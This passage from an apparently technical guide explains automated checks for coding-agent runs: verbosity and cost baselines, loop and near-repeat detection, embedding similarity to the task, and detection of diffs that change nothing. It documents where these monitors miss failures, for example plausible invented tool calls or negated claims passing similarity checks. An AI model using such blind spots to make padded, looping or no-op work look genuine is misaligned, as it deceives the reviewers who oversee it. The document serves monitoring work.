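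Cost and the size of changes can also depend on how far an agent has got in a project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and had to build on its own earlier code. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, while the number of lines changed, relative to the size of the program, fell from 97.4% early in a problem to 29.5% late. Compared with a baseline from early stages, an ordinary late run would look too expensive and its changes would look too small. The baseline for late runs therefore needs trusted runs from a similar stage, or a correction for program size like the one for transcript length.

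Orlanski and colleagues also measured padding directly, with a score they call verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines of code)

A set of 137 rules identifies wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 60/200 = 0.30. Because the score is a share of the program's lines, a program can grow without becoming more verbose.

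Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the agents' attempts. It averaged 0.44 in the agents' code, 2.3 times the 0.19 found in 473 human-maintained Python projects. It grew by 0.0144 per stage for the agents and by 0.0022 per sampled commit in the typical human project. These rates are only roughly comparable, because a stage adds a whole set of features and the sampled commits can be any distance apart. Most of the agents' increase came from duplicated code, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

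These averages are unsuitable as a baseline for any particular project. They include code that failed its tests, and even good projects can score high. The widely used library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Prompts that told agents to avoid verbose code also lowered verbosity by roughly a third in the three models tested, but in most cases verbosity still grew from stage to stage.

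Newer models also differ widely. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave four of them 35 problems from the same benchmark, and pass rates were close to the maximum. They measured a related property, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than ten independent paths. When both models were given the same general reminder about code quality, that share was 0.046 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.696 for GPT-6 Luna. A limit based on Haiku's programs would flag almost everything Luna wrote.

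## Checking repetition: repeated text, repeated calls and cycles

Repetition checks compare the parts of a run with each other, so they distinguish 90 different steps from one step repeated 90 times, which a step count can't do. Good runs contain repetition too, so the result still needs a baseline of trusted runs for comparison.

### Repeated text

One check splits a text into overlapping sequences of words, usually three or more at a time, and calculates

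repeated share = 1 − (number of distinct sequences) / (number of all sequences)

Suppose the agent working on the date parser writes "I will check the parser again" three times in a row. The 18 words contain 16 three-word sequences, of which only 6 are distinct, so the repeated share is 1 − 6/16 = 0.625. A text in which no three-word sequence recurs scores 0. Using longer sequences sets a stricter standard for what counts as repetition, because ordinary prose often repeats three-word sequences but rarely eight-word ones.

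A file compressor such as gzip offers a measure that needs no sequence length. It replaces a passage that occurred earlier with a short instruction to copy it, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = compressed size / original size

An ordinary 6,000-byte report might compress to 2,400 bytes with gzip, a ratio of 0.40. A report of the same size made of one 600-byte paragraph written ten times might compress to 360 bytes, a ratio of 0.06, because gzip stores little more than the first copy.

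Short texts compress poorly, and code usually compresses further than prose, so the trusted texts should be similar in length and kind to the output being checked. gzip only detects repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it misses a paragraph that recurs after a longer gap.

### Exact loops

For tool calls, the log allows a more precise test. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop as a repeated call with the same arguments and the same result:

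x(t) = (κ(a(t)), o(t))

s(t) = 1 if x(t) = x(i) for some earlier step i, and 0 otherwise

where a(t) is the tool call at step t and o(t) is its result. The function κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. A run loops if s(t) = 1 for at least one step. On the date parser, the log might look like this:

| Step | Call | Result | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the parser | original code | 0 |
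| 2 | run the tests | one failure | 0 |
| 3 | read the parser | original code | 1 |
| 4 | edit the parser | saved | 0 |
| 5 | run the tests | all pass | 0 |
| 6 | read the parser | edited code | 0 |

Only step 3 is a loop. A rule that compared calls but ignored their results would also flag steps 5 and 6, where the agent tested its edit and read the new version.

The check detects a loop only if the results match character for character. If the test tool prints how long the tests took, two otherwise identical results will differ and the check will miss the loop. Removing times, dates and process IDs before comparing helps prevent this.

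OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, part of an open-source platform for coding agents, requires more repetition. It treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result at least four times in a row, or when the same action ends in an error three times in a row. It also checks for two action-result pairs that keep alternating. Because it compares the agent's stated thought along with each action, it can miss an agent that repeats an action but rewords its reasoning each time.

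The same run can contain a loop under one definition but not the other. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, did some other work, and then ran the same search twice more. All three searches returned the same server because the agent did not mark it as visited until later. This is a loop under Chen and colleagues' definition, but three searches interrupted by other work would not trigger the rule of four in a row.

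Some rules for detecting repeated calls ignore what the calls return. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reacts to any five identical calls in a row. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs of three or more identical calls on consecutive turns and found them in 12.4% of one model's samples. The published example is an agent that entered "HEAD NORTH" three times, but without the results a reader can't tell whether the agent was stuck or moving north.

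All of these rules take little compute. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), which checks for patterns such as a command repeated with the same failure, reads only the execution record and makes no model calls.

### Near-repeats

An agent can also repeat itself with small variations, for example by reading lines 1 to 200 of a file and later lines 1 to 210. A near-repeat check turns each step into a list of numbers, v, and finds the two most similar steps that are not next to each other:

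near-repeat score = highest cos(v(i), v(j)) among all pairs of steps at least two apart

The lists can be embeddings or word counts. Suppose the agent writes "I will read the parser file" at step 3 and "I will read the parser again" at step 7. Each sentence has six different words, and five appear in both, so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 5/(√6 × √6) = 0.83.

Adjacent steps often share wording because an agent that has just opened the parser is likely to mention it in the next step. A check that skips comparisons between adjacent steps can still detect a cycle of two alternating steps, because its repeats are two steps apart.

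Other rules compare only consecutive steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating a cosine similarity above 0.95 as a near-repeat. This catches a slightly altered retry but can miss an agent that alternates between two quite different steps. *Improving Methodologies* compares consecutive pieces of reasoning by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Its threshold is 75%, so it would narrowly fail to flag the two sentences about the parser, which share 5 of 7 distinct words, or 71%.

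The near-repeat score tends to rise with length because longer runs have more pairs of non-adjacent steps. A run of 32 steps has 465 such pairs, and a run of 90 has 3,916. The score therefore needs either a baseline of trusted runs of similar length or the length correction described earlier.

### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues measured loops mainly on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. Long histories can exceed the text a model can process, so agent software often replaces older steps with a summary. With summarization at a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model looped in 57.3% of runs.

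The increase is partly because the summary can lose the record of a completed call. To test this, the researchers took 300 points in summarised runs and either kept or deleted the record of the most recent call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. But a record does not prevent all loops. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

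A team that starts summarising histories needs new trusted runs, because the old ones will contain too few loops. OpenClaw's *Loop detection* describes a safeguard that starts after the software has shortened the history and retried. It checks for a repeated combination of tool, arguments and result, and stops the run if it finds one.

### How often looping runs fail

In all six models that Chen and colleagues compared under summarisation, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one, by 59.5% to 33.4% on average. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 48% against 12%. That model looped in 34.3% of its 300 runs, so the counts follow from the published percentages:

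| | Loop | No loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 49 | 23 | 72 |
| Succeeded | 54 | 174 | 228 |
| Total | 103 | 197 | 300 |

About half of the looping runs succeeded, so a check for loops is better for choosing which runs to read than for rejecting runs. If the check flagged every run with at least one loop, its recall on failed runs would be 68% (49/72) and its false positive rate 24% (54/228). Its precision would be 48%, twice the 24% base rate of failure.

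Precision is higher for Qwen3-8B, because 85% of its looping runs failed. But 68% of its loop-free runs failed too, so a flag adds less information than it does for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The link between loops and failure in these figures may not be causal, because hard tasks tend to produce long runs, and long runs have more opportunities to loop. Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 10.5 more actions on average than its loop-free ones. Even when the model had its full history, loops rose from 2.3% of its first five steps to 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Training this model to avoid loops also left its success rate almost unchanged, although two larger models improved.

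### Finding cycles in a stock-market assistant

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried to detect cycles rather than failed runs. They collected 1,575 runs of one application, a stock-market assistant, and labelled 57 of them as bad cycles, in which the agent either hit the application's recursion limit or kept regenerating information it already had. Runs whose only fault was unnecessary steps counted as good.

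| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Repeated call sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Text similarity | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Call sequences and text similarity | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The call-graph method counts how often each part of the application calls each other part. It flags a run if one of these counts is more than 1.4 standard deviations above the average count in the same run. It flagged 525 good runs because frequent calls between two parts are normal in this application. The method also compares counts only within a run, so if an agent repeats every kind of call equally often, no count exceeds the average and the method flags nothing.

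The sequence method looks for series of three or more calls that recur unusually often within a run. The text method compares the outputs of calls that share a parent in the call graph, and flags a run if two outputs have a cosine similarity above 0.85. It found 52 of the 57 bad cycles but also flagged 267 good runs. The main cause of these false positives was tables of daily share prices, which had similar embeddings even when the prices of two companies differed substantially.

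The combined method first looks for a repeated sequence and then checks whether the outputs are similar. Its published precision and recall correspond to finding about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and wrongly flagging about 30 good runs. The paper's summary compares its F1 of 0.72 with 0.08 for call structure, but that lower score is for the call graph. Repeated call sequences alone scored 0.45, so the gain from combining the two checks is smaller, though still large.

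George and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the same runs they used to report the results, so the combined method would probably do somewhat worse on new runs. The data also include only 57 bad cycles, all from one application, so the figures are weak evidence about other kinds of agent.

### Innocent repetition

The price tables are one example of repetition that is part of the work. Other common kinds affect the checks differently:

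| Innocent repetition | Repeated text | Exact loop | Near-repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling a job until it finishes | if the agent repeats its comments | yes, while the status is unchanged | yes |
| Paging through results | rarely | no, the arguments change | yes |
| Filling in a template | yes | no | yes |
| Rerunning tests after an edit | rarely | only if the results are identical | yes |

Polling means asking repeatedly whether a job has finished. Repeated requests that return "running" count as an exact loop, even when the agent is right to wait. An older version of OpenHands compared shell results only by the command and its exit code, the number that indicates success or failure, so four identical status checks could trigger its loop check even if the printed progress had changed each time.

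Sometimes a faulty tool, rather than the agent, causes a real loop. In a bug report on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes a status tool that kept returning "RUNNING" after the command had finished. The agent kept polling until the user cancelled.

When an agent pages through search results or a long file, each call has a different page number or starting line, so exact matching doesn't flag the calls. A near-repeat check may still flag the calls or the pages they return, because they can be similar.

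Templates mainly affect the text checks. If the date parser needs one test for each month, a correct file may contain twelve almost identical blocks. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ended a response as a repeating pattern after a user asked for an internet address in binary. The address includes a run of at least 80 zeros. The reply in the forum thread, *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, called this a false positive.

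A language model that checks for loops can make the same mistake. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, used one that flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. The developer SandyTao520 explained in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (2026) that the model had received only the recent turns, not the user's request. The fix gave the model the request and told it to compare the arguments of the calls.

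Rerunning tests is harder to classify. If an edit to the parser leaves the same test failing with the same message, the second test run meets the definition of an exact loop, even though the agent has learned that its edit didn't work. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing both the action and the state of the environment, such as the agent's location and inventory. Its method intervenes only when the agent proposes an action it has already executed twice in the same state. For a coding agent, the state could be a fingerprint of the current files, which changes with every edit.

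Counting only consecutive calls also avoids flagging this routine. The agent library koda-core reacts to five identical calls with no other call in between, so a cycle of reading, editing and testing does not trigger it. However, such a rule misses real loops that include other calls, like the server search.

Near-repeats are the weakest evidence of trouble. Chen and colleagues looked for calls to the same tool that had slightly different arguments, or that had different arguments but returned an identical result. With its full history, Qwen3-8B made such calls in 75.7% of tasks, and the odds of failure were lower in those tasks than in the others (odds ratio 0.68, where 1 means no difference). Exact loops were associated with higher odds of failure (odds ratio 1.62).

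Repeated calls that returned a new result had an odds ratio of 2.00, higher than the ratio for exact loops. Requiring the result to match as well as the call identifies wasted steps more accurately, but this comparison gives no reason to think it predicts failure better. Task difficulty and run length may partly explain all of these ratios.

### What repetition checks miss

Many bad runs contain no repetition. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* adapted George and colleagues' approach to the customer service runs described earlier. One score counted repeated calls with the same arguments, whatever they returned, and repeated moves from one tool to another. It was above zero in 27.2% of failed runs and 14.1% of trusted runs. Flagging every run with a score above zero would have missed nearly three quarters of the failures.

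That score had an AUROC of 0.570. A near-repeat score based on word counts reached 0.660, and the two together reached 0.670, below the 0.716 for counting steps. An agent that stops early, as most of the failing ones did, has little chance to repeat itself. The near-repeat score did better partly because agents that gave up used similar wording in several steps, so it may have detected the language of giving up more than any cycle.

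Drift without repetition is just as hard to find. An agent that rewrites the date parser for speed can read new files, make new edits and get new results at every step. An agent can also hide a loop by accident if it reads an unchanged file with the file viewer and then again with a shell command. Both calls return the same information, but an exact-loop check counts both steps as new because the calls don't match.

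## Checking similarity to the task with embeddings

A similarity check uses embeddings to compare the subject of the output with that of the task, which length and repetition checks don't measure.

### From text to a vector

An embedding model breaks a text into tokens. A neural network gives each token a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "March" gets different numbers in "14 March" and in "March of the Penguins". Many models average these lists into one list for the whole text, which is called pooling. The result is the text's embedding, which can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with many dimensions. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compares 24 models that produce between 384 and 4,096 numbers per text.

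Developers usually train these models on examples of similar and dissimilar texts. Training moves the embeddings of similar texts closer together and pushes the others apart. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose a toy model produces only three numbers per text. The date parser task gets (3, 4, 0), a report on a fix to the parser gets (4, 3, 0), and a report on the colours of a web page gets (0, 3, 4). Each arrow has length 5, so

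cos(task, parser report) = (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96

cos(task, colour report) = (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48

The colour report has nothing to do with dates, but scores 0.48 because all three embeddings have a large middle number. Real embeddings often share a component like this, which raises the similarity of unrelated texts.

### What to embed

For a research or writing task, the obvious text to embed is the final document. Code is harder to compare with the task, because a diff is mostly symbols and names, while the task is an ordinary sentence. A plain description of the diff, such as "checks the number of days in each month and adds a test for 30 February", is easier to compare.

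The agent should not write that description, since it could describe the assigned task instead of what it changed. A script can list the changed files and functions, or a separate model can summarise the diff. That model should not see the task text, because it might borrow the task's wording and raise the similarity score.

Embedding each step can show where a run left the task, but averaging the steps hides this. If nine steps have a similarity of 0.60 to the task and one has 0.10, the average is 0.55. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested averaged step embeddings on agents' plans, some of which a language model had corrupted by inserting one to three wrong steps. The best of three standard detectors had an F1 of 0.69. The test had 836 corrupted plans and 1,000 good ones, so flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63.

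Using the lowest step score keeps a single unusual step visible, but longer runs have more chances of a low score, and routine steps such as listing a folder don't resemble any particular task. A compromise is to use the lowest average over several consecutive steps.

Long texts need splitting, partly because teams often embed only the beginning. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cut the agent's text at 4,000 characters when it compared embedding models on agent runs, so drift after that point could not affect the score.

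Length also changes the similarity score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average similarity between them. The average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words with the embedding model BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with another model, mpnet. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) suggests that the cause may be pooling over text that moves from one subject to another, rather than length itself. Splitting outputs into passages of similar length, each mostly on one subject, reduces both problems. The scores are comparable only if the trusted outputs are split the same way.

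### Comparing with the task or with trusted runs

A check can compare the output with the task text or with the centre of the trusted runs (the average of their embeddings). As usual with trusted runs, the weakness of the centre is that it contains no information about what this user asked for.

The centre is also less useful if the trusted runs cover many subjects, because the average embedding of fixes to date parsers, payment forms and login pages isn't close to any of them. The centre works better for an agent that does one kind of job, such as answering airline customers.

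A few trusted runs are enough to estimate a centre. In Naagarajan and Streif's smaller set of customer service runs, the AUROC was 0.857 with all 21 trusted runs and still 0.776 with three. Setting a threshold takes more runs, because three show very little about how much good runs normally vary.

### Why a cut-off of 0.5 means little

Each embedding model has its own range of similarity scores, so a score of 0.5 does not mean "half similar". In Liu and Shu's data, random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.11 with mpnet and 0.52 with BGE. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag most of these pairs as unrelated with mpnet, but the average pair would pass with BGE.

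*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. The right threshold for code also depends on the model. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports that a similarity of 0.71 is already a strong match with BGE-small, while the equivalent with E5-small is about 0.92.

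Models agree much better on how to rank pairs by similarity. Any two of Tacheny's models ranked two sentence pairs in opposite orders only 8.0% to 14.8% of the time. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), which matches idioms across languages, two models' scores for 18,785 pairs had a rank correlation of 0.784.

Tacheny corrects the scale by fitting a curve from each model's cosine to human ratings. This raised the precision of a 0.8 threshold from between 29% and 73%, depending on the model, to between 79% and 86%. To do the same for agents, a team would need people to rate many pairs of tasks and outputs, so using trusted runs as the reference takes less work.

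### Standardising against trusted runs

To standardise the score, first measure the similarity of each trusted run to its own task. Then calculate

standardised similarity = (similarity of the new run − trusted mean) / trusted standard deviation

Suppose the new run on the date parser has a similarity of 0.41 to its task, and the 200 trusted runs have a mean similarity of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standardised similarity is (0.41 − 0.55) / 0.08 = −1.75. If the trusted scores follow a bell curve, about 8 of the 200 are this low or lower. The run is unusual, but a threshold of −2 would not flag it.

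A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would flag the run, along with about 53 of the 200 trusted runs. With a different embedding model, the trusted mean might be 0.86 and the standard deviation 0.02. A run with a similarity of 0.825 would then also score −1.75, although 0.825 looks high on its own.

Similarity scores are usually less skewed than lengths, so the mean and standard deviation often work well enough. If the trusted set contains a few extreme runs, the median and MAD are safer here too. The trusted scores must be recomputed whenever the embedding model or the way of splitting texts changes.

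### Comparing with 99 other tasks

The other remedy is to check whether the output is closer to its own task than to other tasks. The evaluator measures the output's similarity to its own task and to 99 others, then ranks the 100 tasks by score. The ranking doesn't depend on the model's scale, because stretching or shifting all the scores leaves their order unchanged.

In the date parser example, the output's own task ranks fourth of 100 because three other tasks are closer to the output. If the output had no connection with its task, every rank would be about equally likely, and the task would be in the top four only 4% of the time. So the output is probably on a related subject, even though it is less similar to its task than most trusted outputs are to theirs.

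Reading the three closer tasks may show why. If the closest is "Make the date parser faster", a reviewer can check whether the agent rewrote code for speed. If it is "Make the calendar reject 31 April", the agent may have used wording that fits both tasks.

The rank needs a baseline too. Fourth place is unusual if nearly all trusted runs have their own task in first place, but it may be ordinary if the other 99 tasks all concern dates. Tasks from the same project make a harder and more useful comparison than tasks from unrelated projects, because almost any output about dates would be closer to a task about dates than to unrelated ones.

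The task texts should also have similar lengths. Liu and Shu found that the BGE embeddings of longer comments were closer to the average direction of all comments (correlation 0.60 with the logarithm of length). A long task description among 99 short ones could therefore rank high for many outputs regardless of their subject.

Advani used a similar idea to train a model rather than to rank scores. Training brought each task closer to its own plan than to plans for other tasks, and F1 rose to about 0.82, but the model did not transfer well between plans written as sentences and plans written as structured tool calls. The wrong steps were also artificial, and some came from an obviously different activity, such as closing a music app during a search for new songs.

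### Results on customer service agents

The most direct test on agent runs is Naagarajan and Streif's customer service study, described earlier. They embedded the agent's side of each conversation and measured its distance from the centre of the trusted runs. The overall AUROC was 0.551, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.480 to 0.624, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The AUROC was higher within each type of task, at 0.694 for airline runs and 0.612 for retail runs. This can happen when the two types have different typical distances from the centre, so that good runs of one type rank above bad runs of the other. The check also did only moderately well on arithmetic and financial questions, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.70 across seven test sets.

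The result depended heavily on the model that played the customer. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, the AUROC was 0.805. It fell to 0.547 when Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, played the customer and the agent's settings stayed the same. The check embedded only the agent's words, so the customer's wording must have affected the score through the agent's replies.

These two values are rough, because the sets contained only 21 and 13 successful runs. The drop was also uneven, since the check still reached 0.745 on airline tasks alone with the open model as the customer. But a team that tests a similarity check on simulated users can't assume it will work equally well with real ones.

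Choosing a different embedding model made less difference. On the runs with GPT-4o as the customer, three models scored between 0.814 and 0.857. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers scored each trusted run against a centre that included it. When they left that run out, the best of the three scores fell to the 0.805 given above.

On the same favourable set, a threshold that flagged about 10% of the trusted runs caught 90 of the 144 failed runs, a recall of 62.5%. Some of the missed runs contained well-formed tool calls with invented details, such as a change to order "#W0000000". The text looked like a normal order change, so its embedding stayed close to the centre. Short hand-offs to a human were easier to catch because their wording was distinctive.

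However, the check did catch some wrong actions. Its AUROC was 0.938 for failures in which the agent made a wrong change, compared with 0.750 for those in which the agent gave up.

These figures all measure failure rather than drift. A customer service agent that fails usually stays on the subject of the request, so the study provides little evidence of how well the check would detect an agent that had moved to a different subject.

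### Sensitivity to the wording of the reference

The wording of the reference text can matter as much as its content. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a vendor's tool that compares users' prompts with short texts about good and bad agent behaviour. Because the tool scores the prompts rather than the agent's output, its results are only indirect evidence about checking agents.

The reference texts were originally maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and the AUROC was 0.51. Wang rewrote them as concrete first-person sentences, such as one about checking a deployment by requesting the live web address, and the AUROC rose to 0.79 with the same embedding model. Wang attributes the gain to grammar, because the new sentences were more like the prompts. But the new sentences also described specific actions instead of abstract ideas, so grammar may not fully explain the gain.

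The test used only 100 prompts, all written for the study. Later changes raised the AUROC to 0.92, but one of them added reference texts based on prompts the tool had misclassified in the same test. The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 for separate prompts from real sessions, but the evaluation section says those results are still to come. The rise from 0.51 to 0.79 therefore shows how sensitive the method is to wording, but not how accurate it would be in use.

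In the date parser example, the instruction "Make the parser reject 30 February" is easier to compare with the description "Makes the parser reject 30 February" than with a list of changed lines. The trusted outputs should be described in the same style, and the original instruction should stay unchanged.

Text from the surrounding software can also distort the comparison. Wang found that automatic notifications, which reached the tool through the same channel as user prompts, caused many false alarms. Filtering them out removed an estimated 80% of the false alarms in the company's own sessions. A similarity check on agents should leave out reminders and status messages that the agent did not write.

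### Swapped answers and real errors

A similarity check that detects artificial errors very well can still fail on real ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested this on question answering, where a model answers from supplied documents. The score averaged three measures: the embedding distance between the answer and the documents, a model's estimate of whether the documents support the answer, and the share of words in the answer without a close match in the documents. For each dataset, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the wrong answers.

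| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | several language models | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |

A higher score means less support from the documents. On the swapped answers, wrong answers averaged 0.493 and good ones 0.110. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. Catching 95% of the wrong answers there required lowering the threshold to 0.060, which also flagged every good answer. Catching 80% still flagged about 90% of the good answers.

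The embedding measure alone also flagged every good answer on HaluEval, so the other two measures did not cause the false alarms. A larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better. The errors were detectable in principle, since a language model asked to judge the answers flagged only 7% of the good ones, though it caught 67% of the errors rather than 95%.

The 50% for WikiBio is the least certain figure, because about 92% of its 238 texts contained errors, leaving only around 19 good ones. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 good answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. None of the datasets contains agent runs. Even so, the contrast is a reason for caution about testing a similarity check by swapping outputs between tasks, because that measures whether the check can detect a change of subject, which is the easiest case.

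### Same subject, opposite meaning

Embeddings mainly capture subject matter, so an answer's similarity to the task falls when the answer was taken from another question. Similarity barely changes when the answer has a wrong date or a false claim about the right person, because nearly all the vocabulary and context of a correct answer remain.

Negation is an extreme example. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

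Cao repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated. Among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner about 52% of the time. Even among pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, this happened about 23% of the time.

For the date parser, "The parser now rejects 30 February" and "The parser still does not reject 30 February" would probably have similar embeddings because both are about the same parser and date, even though the first reports a success and the second a failure.

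Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues used a language model to edit documents so that each edited version contradicted one of the original's claims. They then measured how strongly search methods matched each version to a query on the same topic. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two recent embedding models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

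BM25, an older method that matches words and gives rare words more weight, scored the original higher in 84% of those pairs. It responds to changed words without representing their meaning. The edits were not perfect. In a sample that deliberately included many doubtful pairs, one human reviewer judged that 42% of the edited documents still supported the original claim, and the other put the share at 12%.

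Some researchers adapt embedding models to handle negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains them on examples written by a language model. Cao instead gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, and keeps the original embedding for other uses. A better score on negated sentences still wouldn't show whether the parser works, because its description can include a false claim that it rejects 30 February.

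Numbers cause similar trouble. Opitz and Michail gave 24 models measurements such as "2 meters", "2.5 meters" and "7 meters" and checked whether closer quantities had more similar embeddings. On average the models ordered 68% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model reached 75%. The two models they examined most closely rated 2.5 meters as more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because the text looks more alike.

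An agent that made the parser reject 29 February even in leap years, or reject 20 February by mistake, would therefore probably pass a similarity check. A text search or a test is a better check for exact values.

### Necessary side work

Similarity checks also flag good runs in which the agent had to do something else first. Suppose a library change has broken the date parser project's build, and the agent has to repair it before it can run any tests. Its output may contain 60 lines about library versions and compiler settings and only 5 lines about dates. A single embedding of the whole output would mostly reflect the build repair, so its similarity to the task would be low.

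Human developers also mix different tasks in one change. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had people label the individual lines of bug-fixing changes, because these changes often include other work. So a low similarity score for part of a change is weak evidence that the agent drifted from the task.

Splitting the diff by file or function makes the result easier to interpret. In the example, the parser change should score high for similarity to the task, and the build repair should score low. If at least one part scores high, some of the work concerns the assigned subject, and a reviewer can then examine the parts that score low. If every part scores low, the agent may have repaired the build and never returned to the parser.

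A reviewer can use the log to help explain the low scores. If it contains a build error from before the repair, and the edited lines concern the library named in that error, the side work was probably necessary. Similarity to something the agent read is not enough to show this, because an agent that follows an old TODO comment will also produce work that resembles the comment. The reviewer needs to check whether the problem prevented the agent from doing its task.

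False positives can also occur when a user describes a symptom rather than its cause. If the instruction is "The checkout page crashes on the last day of the month", the correct fix might be a change to the date parser that mentions neither checkout nor crashes. Its similarity to the instruction would be low, and tasks about dates could easily rank above its own. If a trusted bug ticket already identifies the date parser as the cause, adding that ticket to the reference can prevent the false alarm. The agent's explanation of the cause should stay out of the reference, as should its plan and its report.

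## Detecting a diff that changes nothing by comparing text, syntax and compiled code

A run can have a normal length, no repeated calls and vocabulary close to the task, and still produce a diff that does nothing. To catch this, a check compares the program before and after the run. Comparing the text is cheapest, but even a reworded comment counts as a difference. Comparing the compiled code ignores such edits, but someone has to build the program twice. A check can start with the text and move down this table, from the cheapest test to the strongest, until the two versions match:

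| Comparison | Command or tool | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | `git diff --quiet START END` | the saved files are identical |
| Text without whitespace | `git diff -w --ignore-blank-lines START END` | only spacing and blank lines differ |
| Text without comments | `git diff -I'^ *#' START END` | every changed line starts with # |
| Syntax tree | Difftastic | the code has the same structure and names |
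| Compiled code | objdiff, or a compiler and a file comparison | this build runs the same instructions |

START and END stand for the Git commits in which the surrounding software saves the files before and after the run. The whitespace and comment commands print nothing if there is a match.

Suppose the date parser is written in Python, and the agent produces this diff:

```
-import uk_dates
 import us_dates
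+import uk_dates

 def parse(text):
-    # read the day first
-    d = int(text.split()[0])
-    check_day(d)
+    # the day comes first
+    day = int(text.split()[0])
+    check_day(day)
```

The diff changes eight lines. It rewords a comment, renames a local variable from `d` to `day`, and swaps two imports (lines that load other code files). It does not make the parser reject 30 February.

### Comparing the text

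An empty diff is the easiest case to detect, though it is not strictly a no-op diff because it contains no edits. According to Git's *diff-options.adoc*, the `--quiet` option suppresses all output and returns an exit code of 0 if there are no differences and 1 if there are. The date parser diff returns 1.

Running `git diff` without naming the two commits can produce a false match. According to Git's manual page (2023), plain `git diff` compares the files with the staging area, where Git collects edits for the next commit, so it shows nothing if the agent has already staged its edits. Comparing with HEAD, the latest commit, reveals staged edits but misses any that the agent has committed. Git also leaves out new files until someone adds them, so the software has to add them before it saves the final copy.

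The `-w` option ignores all whitespace within lines, and `--ignore-blank-lines` ignores changes that only add or remove blank lines. If an agent changes a file's line endings, every line may appear in the diff, and `--ignore-cr-at-eol` hides only that difference. Git still compares line by line, so a long line split in two will show up.

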